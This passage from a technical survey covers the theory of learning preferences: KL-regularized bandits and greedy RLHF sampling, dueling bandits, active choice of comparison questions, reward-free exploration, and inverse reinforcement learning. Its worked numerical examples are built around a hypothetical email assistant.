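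How strong the penalty must be is clearest for bandits with numerical rewards between 0 and 1. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse a version of UCB that adds the usual bonus to each average and then uses the formula for π* instead of always pulling the top arm. For A arms and T rounds, there are two cases:

- If β is above √(A/T), regret is at most of order A · (ln T)²/β, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order A · ln T/β.
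- If β is below √(A/T), the penalty hardly matters and regret is of order √(AT), as for ordinary bandits.

With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the boundary is at β = 0.03. But the squared logarithm adds a large factor to the fast rate. For β = 0.1, with constants set to 1, the fast rate is about 8,500, while √(AT · ln T) is 960. The fast rate becomes smaller only after about 3.4 million rounds.

### When greedy sampling is enough

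The penalty can also replace deliberate exploration. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse an algorithm with no bonus. In each round, people compare an answer from the current policy with one from π_ref. The algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood and puts the estimates straight into the formula for the best policy.

Greedy sampling still draws answers at random, so one unlucky result can't make the agent abandon the best answer, as it can under the Greedy rule for bandits. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula multiplies an answer's probability under π_ref by at least e^(−1/β) (the last section gave the upper limit, e^(1/β)). With β = 1, an answer that has a 10% probability under π_ref still has a probability of at least 3.7%, however low its estimated reward. The agent therefore keeps collecting evidence about it, and regret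 grows only like ln T.

These limits also remove the need for pessimism with a fixed dataset, as long as the data cover the answers of π_ref. About 1/ε comparisons are then enough, without margins of error. Both results also hold for preferences that no reward function can describe, such as when a user prefers draft A to B, B to C and C to A. The target is then the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to give the preferred answer.

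These guarantees weaken as β shrinks, because the regret bound contains a factor of e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is 22,000, and a draft that π_ref writes 10% of the time may fall to a probability of one in 220,000. For a fixed dataset, the bound is 6 · e^(2/β+1)/β times a term that depends on coverage, the number of hypotheses and ε. The part before that term is about 120 for β = 1 and 79 billion for β = 0.1. Online DPO samples without a bonus, so one would expect it to fail when the penalty is weak, as it does in the example by Xie and colleagues.

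Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling on small simulated problems with six actions and β = 1. Its regret was slightly higher overall than that of optimistic methods but grew at about the same rate. This setting favours greedy sampling because at β = 1 the penalty guarantees plenty of exploration.

### Penalised reward and ordinary reward

All the fast rates concern the penalised objective. An agent can have zero regret on that objective and still make many mistakes by the user's standard. In the example with two drafts and β = 1, the best penalised policy sends the worse draft 27% of the time forever. After 10,000 messages, its ordinary regret is about 2,700, although its penalised regret is zero. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on the penalised objective may not have optimal ordinary regret.

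Meeting the ordinary standard requires weakening the penalty as the target accuracy increases. Suppose π_ref gives the best answer with probability p. Always giving that answer incurs a penalty of β · ln(1/p), so the best penalised policy falls short of the highest reward by at most this amount. Setting β = ε/(2 ln(1/p)) keeps the shortfall to at most ε/2 and leaves the other ε/2 for errors in learning. The fast rate of d/(βε) comparisons then becomes of order d · ln(1/p)/ε², which is the ordinary 1/ε² rate.

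The effect on greedy sampling is much worse. If π_ref gives the best answer once in 1,000 attempts and ε is 0.1, β has to be about 0.007, and the factor e^(1/β) in the regret bound is 10⁶⁰.

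## Choosing which questions to ask people

In the last section, a dataset or the current policy usually determined which answers people compared. An agent that chooses its own questions can often learn as much by asking far fewer of them. The reduction depends on what the agent needs to know. For example, finding the best of several options takes far fewer questions than ranking them all.

### Dueling bandits

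In a dueling bandit, the agent picks two of K options in each round and learns only which one wins. Yue, Broder and colleagues introduced this setting in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), with search engines in mind. A search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and record which method's results attract more clicks, although few users could give either method a meaningful score.

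Let ε(b,b′) be the probability that option b beats option b′, minus one half. If b* is the best option and the agent compares b₁ with b₂, its strong regret for that round is ε(b*,b₁) + ε(b*,b₂). Its weak regret is the smaller of the two terms. Suppose the email assistant shows the user two drafts of each reply, and the best style beats the second-best 60% of the time and the third-best 80% of the time. Showing drafts in the second-best and third-best styles gives a strong regret of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and a weak regret of 0.1. Weak regret suits a user who takes the better draft and ignores the other. Strong regret is zero only if both drafts are in the best style, and then the assistant learns nothing from the choice.

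Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate at random and compare it with each remaining option in turn.
2. Drop any option that the candidate beats with high confidence.
3. When an option beats the candidate with high confidence, make it the new candidate. Also drop every option that was behind the old candidate, even by a little.

Dropping options that were only slightly behind is safe if the options have a true order and each one beats distant options at least as often as near ones. An option that was behind the old candidate is then very unlikely to be better than the option that clearly beat that candidate. Expected regret is of order K · log T/ε, where ε is the best option's margin over the runner-up. Yue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. UCB's gap-dependent bound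 has the same form, so seeing only winners instead of numerical rewards doesn't change the rate.

The algorithm has to avoid close contests between bad options. Suppose the best style nearly always beats two poor ones, and one of these beats the other 51% of the time. Finding out which of the two is better takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons, and each adds about 1 to strong regret. A knockout tournament could end up making these comparisons, whereas Interleaved Filter can drop both styles once a good candidate has beaten them.

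### When preferences run in a circle

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time, and there may not be one. Suppose five people share the inbox, and the assistant can write short, friendly or detailed replies. From best to worst, two people rank the styles short, friendly, detailed. One ranks them friendly, detailed, short, and two rank them detailed, short, friendly. If the assistant asks one of the five at random to compare two styles, short beats friendly 80% of the time, friendly beats detailed 60% of the time, and detailed beats short 60% of the time. Every style loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

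Interleaved Filter assumes an order that doesn't exist here, so its result depends on where it starts. If it starts with short, it nearly always ends with detailed. If it starts with detailed, it ends with friendly, and if it starts with friendly, it ends with short. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, report that such problems arise regularly in data from search engines, and that algorithms which assume a Condorcet winner may never reach a decision.

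Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, offers several substitutes:

- A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options. Here every style beats exactly one other, so all three tie.
- A Borda winner has the highest average win rate. This is short, with 60%, against 50% for detailed and 40% for friendly.
- A von Neumann winner is a random mixture that no option beats more than half the time. The assistant would write 60% detailed replies and 20% of each other kind. This is the equilibrium that Wu and colleagues' greedy sampling aims for when no reward function fits the preferences.

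More data can't settle which rule to use, because the rules disagree even when the win rates are known exactly.

There is always at least one Copeland winner, and Zoghi and colleagues give two algorithms for finding one. The first picks an option that could still be a winner and compares it with the opponent most likely to show that it isn't. Its regret bound is of order K² + K · log T, compared with K² · log T for earlier methods that didn't require a Condorcet winner. For 100 options and a million rounds, that is about 11,000 instead of 138,000, ignoring constants. Algorithms for the Condorcet case are not a safe replacement because, as *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) points out, an optimal one may check only that each rival loses to some other option, which doesn't show which option beats the most others.

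### Ranking answers with few comparisons

Suppose people's preferences have an order and people never make mistakes when comparing answers. To rank K answers, the agent can insert each one into a sorted list. It asks people to compare the new answer with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. This takes about K · log₂ K comparisons. No method can do much better, because there are K! possible rankings and, in the worst case, each comparison rules out at most half of the remaining ones.

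Choosing pairs at random is much less efficient. If two answers are neighbours in the true ranking, only a direct comparison can show which is better, so a random sample must include every pair of neighbours to determine the full ranking.

| Answers to rank | Insertion, at most | Every pair once | Random pairs, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | 28 | 73 |
| 100 | 573 | 4,950 | 25,600 |

In the last column, the same pair can come up more than once. Even without repeats, ranking 100 answers by comparing pairs in random order takes 99% of all pairs on average.

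The advantage of numerical scores over comparisons depends on how the comparisons are chosen. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, show that ranking K answers takes on the order of K² · log K sampled comparisons but only K direct scores. They put the advantage at about 24 times for eight answers. If the comparisons are well chosen, ranking eight answers takes 17 comparisons against 8 scores, an advantage of about two times. Finding only the best of the eight takes seven comparisons.

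When people's answers are noisy, drafts next to each other in the ranking take many comparisons to order, because they are usually the closest in reward. If two drafts differ by 1 in reward, the better one wins 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and by Hoeffding's inequality 35 comparisons are enough to identify it with 95% confidence. If they differ by 0.1, the better one wins 52.5% of the time and the number rises to about 3,000.

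### Picking informative pairs

If the reward is linear in known features, the answer to one question also improves predictions about other pairs. The agent can therefore ask about the pair whose reward difference has the widest margin of error, using the same determinant as for linear bandits. Statisticians call this D-optimal design.

In the earlier example with jokes and greetings, 999 of 1,000 comparisons were about greetings and only one was about jokes. A D-optimal agent would have split them about equally, making the margin for jokes 22 times narrower and the margin for greetings only 1.4 times wider. If the random sample had contained equal numbers of each, choosing the questions would have made no difference.

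Schlaginhaufen and colleagues apply this idea to batches of trajectories. Their agent collects pairs until asking about all of them would increase the determinant by a set factor. It then picks the most informative pairs one by one, and stops when its questions would provide as much information as asking about every pair once. They cite a proof by Ayush Sekhari and colleagues that in the worst case, regret of order √T still requires on the order of T questions. But in a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the selective agent reached the highest reward with significantly fewer questions than agents that asked about every pair. A program answered the questions using the true reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether the most informative questions are also harder for people.

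### When near-ties are worth asking about

The widest margin isn't always the best guide. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider an agent that must predict which answer wins in every pair. Suppose it has these estimates:

| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Margin minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
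| C | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A rule based only on margins selects pair A, although its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, an older rule, selects pair C, which has the smallest estimated difference. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule selects pair B using the last column, which shows how far the margin must shrink before the winner is clear.

They also give an example with d unrelated features, each with its own pair of answers. The answers in one pair differ by a small ε, and those in every other pair differ by 1. A rule that keeps all the margins about equal needs on the order of d/ε² questions, because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, for d = 100 and ε = 0.1 the greedy rule needs 200 questions instead of 10,000.

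Resolving near-ties is worth this effort only if the agent needs the order of every pair. If it just has to choose a draft, misordering two drafts whose values differ by 0.1 makes its choice worse by at most 0.1, and has no effect if a third draft is clearly better than both. Zhao and Jun defend the goal of ordering every pair by noting that a reward model that identifies the best answer can still rank the second and third in the wrong order. This matters in RLHF because training also uses the scores of answers that aren't the best.

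The greedy rule was tested on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Only a linear reward was trained, using fixed features from a small language model, Gemma 2, and labels were requested in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The rule also led to better choices from sets of eight answers, as scored by two other reward models, though some of these differences were within the margin of error.

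Zhao and Jun prove their guarantee on the number of labels for a more complicated algorithm, which ends by asking all its chosen questions again. It does this because the confidence bound is valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions. For 100 pairs with ten features and δ = 0.05, the formula for its warm-up phase gives about 2.5 million labels. The version they tested on synthetic data used five labels per feature.

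### Active selection can also mislead

Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, study how to find the best language model for each kind of prompt. If one model beats another with probability p, they ask about that pair in proportion to p(1−p), so an even contest gets 2.8 times as many questions as one that the better model wins 90% of the time. The regret of the final choice shrinks like 1/√T after T comparisons, and a lower bound shows that no way of choosing pairs can improve this rate in the worst case. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, their method often did substantially better than choosing pairs at random, while three other active methods sometimes did worse.

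Uneven sampling is risky if the preference model is wrong. In the shared inbox, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks short first, because its ranking then matches the average win rates. If the assistant almost never compares short with friendly, the same model ranks friendly first, although friendly has the lowest average win rate. Roy and colleagues deal with this by fixing the importance of each pair in advance, then giving more weight to answers to questions the method was less likely to ask.

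In the original RLHF experiments of 2017, people compared pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, note that choosing pairs this way made results worse on some tasks. Their method picks a promising answer, then chooses a second answer to compare with it by weighing how strong the second answer is against how uncertain it is which of the two people would prefer. In 38 runs on a two-dimensional test function, weighting these two factors equally required the fewest questions.

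### Exploring first and asking later

An agent can also explore its environment before anyone gives it a goal. In 2020, Chi Jin and colleagues called this reward-free exploration. For each state and each step of the episode, their algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find policies that get there often. It then follows a random mixture of these policies to collect data on every action. It can ignore states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because they hardly affect the value of any policy under any reward.

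When people reveal a reward, the agent plans for it using the model it has already learned, without exploring further. If they change their minds, it plans again. The email assistant could first learn from a simulated inbox how messages and moods follow each other, and then ask the user what to prioritise.

Preparing for every possible reward function takes more data than learning one task. A reward function specified later could make any set of next states valuable, so the agent has to estimate the whole distribution of next states, as R-MAX does. This adds a factor of S to the amount of data needed.

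If there are only M possible rewards, the agent needs M averages for each state-action pair, which suggests a factor of log M instead. Chen and Zhang (2026) proved in September, in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, that this factor is enough, without a burn-in. The table uses their survey of earlier results by Jin and colleagues, Pierre Ménard and colleagues, Gen Li and colleagues, and Ridel and Cohen. The example has S = 100, A = 10, H = 10, ε = 1 and M = 1,000, and leaves out constants and other logarithms.

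| Result | Possible rewards | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | any | S²AH⁵/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε | 10¹⁶ |
| Ménard and colleagues | any | S²AH³/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Gen Li and colleagues | M, unseen | (SAH³/ε² + S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε) · ln M | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Ridel and Cohen | M, unseen | (SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε) · ln M | 7 × 10⁹ |
| Chen and Zhang | M, known | SAH³ · ln M/ε² | 7 × 10⁶ |

Learning the 1,000 tasks separately would take 10⁹ episodes. Chen and Zhang's algorithm shares one model of the environment among all the tasks. Before each episode it draws one of the rewards at random and follows an optimistic plan for it. From time to time it calculates a cautious estimate of each task's value from fresh data, then raises the probability of drawing the rewards whose optimistic and cautious estimates differ most. A lower bound of order SAH³ · min(log M, S)/ε² shows that the rate is optimal until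 log M exceeds S. The full bound also contains a logarithm raised to the fourth power, and that fourth power is about 40,000 in this example for δ = 0.05.

Unlike the earlier algorithms, this one must be given the M rewards in advance, which suits a designer who can list what users might want. If a reward has ten adjustable weights and each can take 100 values, there are 10²⁰ candidates, but ln M is only 46, so the algorithm still needs fewer episodes than preparing for any possible reward would take. However, it plans for every candidate before each episode, which would be computationally impossible with 10²⁰ candidates.

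### From comparisons to ordinary rewards

An agent that learns from comparisons may not need a special learning algorithm. In 2023, Yuanhao Wang, Qinghua Liu and Chi Jin described an interface between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Whenever the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, the interface does the following:

1. Check whether all the reward functions that fit the answers so far nearly agree about this trajectory, relative to a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, return the value they agree on and ask nothing.
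2. Otherwise, ask people to compare the trajectory with the reference many times. Convert the win rate into a reward difference with the Bradley–Terry formula and return that.
3. Discard the reward functions that don't fit the new result.

The interface asks a question only when earlier answers don't determine the reward, like a KWIK learner that outputs "I don't know". The eluder dimension of the set of reward functions limits how many questions it asks. The ordinary algorithm must tolerate small errors in the rewards, and the set must contain the true reward function.

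The algorithm still needs as many episodes as it would with numerical rewards, and that number can grow with the number of states. The number of human answers depends on the reward functions instead. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give Wang and colleagues' bound for d features as κ²d³/ε² answers, where κ is 1 divided by the smallest logistic slope. The table compares this bound with the optimal rate for episodes, SAH³/ε², for ten actions, ten steps and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum total reward. In the table, total rewards differ by at most 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so κ is about 5.

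| States | Reward features | Episodes | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10⁶ | 320,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 10⁸ | 320,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 10⁶ | 320 million |

If there are 100 times as many states, the assistant needs 100 times as many episodes, but the number of answers it needs doesn't change. That number depends on the number of features, d, and increases 1,000-fold when d increases tenfold, while the number of episodes stays the same. If every state-action pair has its own unrelated reward, d equals SA, so the number of answers again grows with the number of states.

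Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace κ² with κ in the bound, which lowers the first figure to about 64,000. Their agent draws a random reward function from those that are plausible given the answers so far and uses an ordinary algorithm to find a good policy for it. People then compare a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. The difference between κ and κ² is much larger when the comparisons are lopsided. If total rewards can differ by 10 and the tolerance is 1, κ is about 22,000, and the bound for five features is 2.8 million answers with κ and 60 billion with κ².

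### Paying to see a reward

These bounds count questions but don't determine when another one is worth its cost. David Krueger and colleagues addressed this in 2016 in "Active reinforcement learning: observing rewards at a cost". Their agent earns a reward at every step but sees it only if it pays a fee. It aims to maximise total reward minus fees. Cercola and colleagues list this among several works that include the cost of questions in the objective.

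Suppose the email assistant knows that the user approves of 70% of drafts. It thinks the approval rate for summaries is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. It can't see whether the user approves of a summary unless it asks, and each question reduces the user's reward by 0.5 points. Without asking, it expects 0.7 points per message from either option.

If the assistant asks about one summary, the person has a 70% chance of approving it. Approval would raise the expected approval rate for summaries to about 75.7%, so the assistant would switch to summaries and gain 0.057 points per message. After a disapproval, it would stay with drafts and gain nothing. The expected gain from asking is therefore about 0.04 points per remaining message, and the question is worth asking if at least 13 messages remain. Asking earlier is better because the assistant can use the answer for more messages.

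Fees also change the best possible regret rate. An ordinary bandit agent learns something from every pull, even when it is exploiting. If observations cost c each, an agent might pay for n of them and then stop. It spends cn, and its remaining uncertainty costs about 1/√n in each of T rounds, for a total of about

cn + T/√n

The best n is (T/2c)^(2/3), which makes the total of order c^(1/3) · T^(2/3). In 2023, Aaron Tucker and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. With T = 10,000 and a fee of c = 1, the formula gives about 290 observations and a total of about 880. Lowering the fee to 0.1 raises the number of observations to about 1,360 and reduces the total to about 410.

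In an MDP, the agent still sees the next state when it doesn't ask a question, so it can learn how the environment works by acting and ask only about rewards. But a question is worth asking only if the agent can reach the states where the answer would change what it does.

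## Inferring preferences from behaviour

People also reveal what they want by acting. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain the observed policy of an expert, usually a person. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes rewards and looks for a good policy. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. The learner could copy the expert instead, but the copied behaviour would not help in situations the expert never faced.

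### Many rewards for one behaviour

Suppose a secretary handled the user's email before the assistant arrived. The secretary drafted a reply whenever the user was relaxed and left the message alone whenever the user was rushed. A draft doesn't change a relaxed user's next mood. A rushed user is relaxed at the next message with probability 20% after a draft and 60% without one. At least three rewards explain the secretary's behaviour:

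- 1 point for doing what the secretary did, and 0 for anything else;
- 1 point whenever the user is relaxed, whatever the secretary does;
- 0 points for everything.

The last reward fits because it is the same for every outcome, which makes every policy optimal. The differences between the rewards show when the environment changes. If drafts become short enough to calm a rushed user, an agent with the second reward will start sending them to rushed users, while an agent with the first will still leave those users alone. An agent with the third has no reason to prefer either action.

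One response is to estimate all the rewards that fit instead of picking one. The feasible reward set contains every reward function, with values between −1 and 1, under which the expert's policy is optimal. For episodes of H steps, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole set with one formula, which is the Bellman equation solved for the reward:

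r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − Σ P_h(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}(s′) − g_h(s,a)

V can be any function of the state and the step h, as long as it is zero after the last step and the rewards stay within their limits. The gap g is zero for the expert's actions and zero or more for all others. Setting both V and g to zero gives a reward of zero everywhere.

Suppose that for a rushed user V is 0.6 now, and at the next message will be 1 if the user is relaxed and 0 if not. Leaving the message alone has an immediate reward of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and drafting has 0.6 − 0.2 − g = 0.4 − g. Any immediate reward for drafting up to 0.4 therefore fits the secretary's behaviour, which would have been the same whether the user quite liked drafts or hated them.

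### Estimating the set

An estimated set of rewards is within ε of the true set if every reward in each set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most ε for every state, action and step. Both directions are needed because a learner could cover the true set by listing all possible rewards, or avoid including any wrong reward by listing only the zero reward.

Metelli and colleagues prove that any algorithm that achieves this with probability 1 − δ needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

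H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S)

samples. This holds even if the learner has a simulator and already knows what the expert does in every state. It still has to learn the transitions, because the limit of 0.4 in the example depends on where drafts lead. As before, H³ becomes H² if the transitions are the same at every step.

The second S in the formula, like the extra S in reward-free exploration, arises because the learner has to allow for every possible V. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with probability 1%, and the learner's estimates are all off by 0.1 percentage points, half of them too high and half too low. If the values of the states are 1 or −1 and unrelated to these errors, the errors mostly cancel and the estimated average value is off by about 0.01. But the feasible set also includes rewards for which the value is 1 exactly where the estimate is too high and −1 where it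 is too low, and then the average is off by 0.1. Reducing an error that is ten times as large to the same level takes 100 times as many samples, a factor of S.

A simple algorithm, US-IRL, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. It draws one sample for every combination of state, action and step, updates its estimate of the transitions, and repeats until every margin of error is below ε. It then outputs the feasible set for the estimated transitions. After n rounds the margins are about H·√((log(SAH/δ) + S)/n), so it needs about H²(log(SAH/δ) + S)/ε² rounds of SAH samples each. The constants in the lower and upper bounds again differ greatly. With S = 100, A = 10, H = 12, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the lower bound is about 3.7 million samples and the upper bound is about 1.6 trillion.

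US-IRL works because a small error in the estimated transition probabilities moves the feasible set only a little. But the set can move a lot if the designer narrows it with a natural restriction, such as requiring rewards to depend only on the state. Suppose the expert's action leads to state X with probability 50.1% and to Y otherwise, while the alternative is an even chance of each. The expert must then like X at least as much as Y. If the learner estimates the probability as 49.9%, it concludes that the expert likes Y at least as much as X. Metelli and colleagues show that the distance between the true and estimated sets can stay at 1 or more, however small the error in the transition probabilities.

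### When there are only demonstrations

Most learners have only a log of what the expert did, perhaps with a second log from somebody else, and can't query the expert in states they choose. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that no amount of such data identifies the feasible set if the logs leave some actions untried. Suppose nobody ever summarised a thread. The reward of 1 point per relaxed user then explains the secretary's behaviour only if a summary wouldn't have calmed the user better than what the secretary did, and the logs contain no evidence about that.

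Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets of rewards. The smaller set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in every environment consistent with the data, and the larger contains those that make the expert optimal in at least one such environment. The true set lies between them. The smaller set is never empty, because it always includes the reward that assigns 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. However, that reward contains no information beyond the demonstrations.

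The definition also has to change for states that the expert never reaches. Earlier work required the expert's policy to be optimal there too, which no log of the expert's behaviour could confirm. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the policy earn the highest total reward from the usual starting point. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, one observation of each state the expert visits is then enough. When the rarest of these states comes up in 1% of episodes, that takes about 300 demonstrations at δ = 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithms. This number doesn't depend on the accuracy ε, but the required length of the other log, which has to show where the actions lead, grows like 1/ε².

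### Degrees of compatibility

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), by the same team, proves that even with a simulator and linear features, estimating the feasible set can require asking what the expert does in every state, which is impractical when there are very many. Suppose there are a million kinds of email, and the only unknown is the reward θ for drafting a reply, while leaving a message alone is worth 0. If the secretary drafted a reply to every kind, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the secretary left one kind alone and drafted replies to the rest, only θ = 0 makes both choices optimal. A learner that has seen the secretary draft replies to 999,999 kinds still can't tell which set is correct.

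The difficulty comes from an all-or-nothing definition. With θ = 1, and all kinds of email equally common, the secretary who ignores one kind loses only a millionth of a point per message, but the feasible set excludes that reward as firmly as any other. The 2024 paper and its extension, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), replace the definition with a number:

incompatibility of r = (best possible total under r) − (expert's total under r)

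The feasible set contains the rewards whose incompatibility is zero. An algorithm takes one candidate reward at a time and checks whether its incompatibility is below a threshold, so it no longer has to output the set.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, starts with reward-free exploration. For each candidate reward, it then estimates the best possible total by planning, estimates the expert's total by averaging over the demonstrations, and subtracts the second from the first. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the second estimate because it is an average. For 1,000 candidates, totals between 0 and 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 2,300 demonstrations are enough, however many states there are. With d linear features, exploration takes on the order of H⁵d²/ε² episodes, which also doesn't depend on the number of states. Without such features, it takes H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes if the candidates may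 include any reward, and the 2024 paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

A compatible reward can still be a bad one to maximise. Lazzati and colleagues use the example of an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. Two candidate rewards both give the muffin 0.99, but the first gives 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, while the second gives 0 for the cake and 1 for the soup. Both have an incompatibility of 0.01, the gap between the muffin and the best option. An agent that maximises the second reward will serve soup, which is worth 0 to the expert if the first reward is correct. A reward that gives 0 to every option has no incompatibility, whatever the expert chooses.

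### Counting surprises over many tasks

Seeing the same person in different tasks removes most of this ambiguity. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward for each task into a known part, such as points for parking the car, and a hidden part shared across tasks, such as the person's concern for pedestrians. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls more than ε short of optimal by the person's standard, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. The agent aims to keep the total number of surprises low.

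If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the hidden reward by binary search. In each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The agent sets a penalty for staying. If the person stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the hidden reward of that state is at least 0.5, and the next penalty is 0.75. If the person leaves, the next penalty is 0.25. Each demonstration covers every state and halves the uncertainty about each one's reward, so about log₂(1/ε) demonstrations are enough to find the rewards to within ε. For hidden rewards between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.01, seven demonstrations are enough, regardless of the number of states. The only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every state's reward, which never changes the best policy here.

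When the tasks come from outside, the agent keeps an ellipsoid of hidden rewards that are still possible and acts optimally for the one at its centre. A surprise means that the person's policy is better than the agent's under the true reward, although it looked no better under the reward at the centre. This rules out half of the ellipsoid. The agent draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half, and its volume is smaller by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of unknown weights. The volume can't shrink forever, because rewards very close to the true one always remain possible. Amin and colleagues derive a limit of

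2d(d+1) · ln(4√d/ε)

surprises. With ε = 0.1, that is about 270 for five weights and 29,000 for 50.

They also prove that the agent cannot avoid at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) surprises. An adversary can present tasks that each depend on a single weight, with the fee set in the middle of the values still possible for that weight. The agent then guesses wrong half the time and learns about only one weight from each mistake. If it chose the tasks itself, it could learn about all the weights from one demonstration. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the binary search, since showing what one would do in every state may take a person much longer than correcting one mistake.

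In practice, people demonstrate single runs rather than whole policies. The bound then rises to about d²/ε² surprises, up to logarithmic factors, with d now equal to the number of states. The person also has to start the demonstration from the state where the agent went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach it.

### If the person makes mistakes

All these bounds assume that the person acts optimally, or at least that the learner knows how far they fall short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors, and the learner sees only the resulting policy.

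Suppose the user reads newsletters every night until two. They may enjoy newsletters more than sleep, or they may want to sleep but lack self-control. Any reward fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching the user in more situations doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the learner knows what the user would do in all of them, so the sample complexity of the problem is infinite. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever policy the agent follows, some reward it can't rule out makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

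Results of this kind usually disappear once the learner prefers simple explanations. Here they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Three absurd explanations are nearly as short as any can be:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what the user does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the user does, 0 otherwise |
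| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the user does, 0 otherwise |

To see why, suppose the shortest explanation that fits is a program a million bits long. Running its planner on its reward gives the user's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any row of the table. If those lines take 1,000 bits, each of the three absurd explanations is at most 1,001,000 bits long.

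We can also reverse the sign of the reward in the correct explanation and have the planner reverse it back. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a user who wants to sleep from one who has exactly the opposite preferences and consistently acts against them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror-image explanation is enough to make the inference fail. The proof depends on the programming language, because program length does. The correct explanation could be the shortest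 in a contrived language, but choosing that language would require already knowing which explanation is correct.

### What extra assumptions and evidence add

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People often agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally, so they must share assumptions beyond favouring simple explanations. The question is how few of these assumptions a learner needs.

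The most common assumption is noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. It rules out the possibility that people want the opposite of what they usually choose, because it assumes they choose better actions more often than worse ones. Their error rate also provides information about how much they care. But the model treats a consistent mistake as a preference. If the user stays up reading newsletters on 90% of nights, it assigns newsletters a value ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than sleep, and more nights of data only increase the certainty of that estimate. Owain Evans and colleagues added specific biases to the planner, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred their strength together with the preferences. This makes it possible to interpret a user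 who installs an app blocker every afternoon and disables it every midnight as someone who wants to sleep. The method works only for biases that the designer has thought of, and a wrong model of the person creates its own problems.

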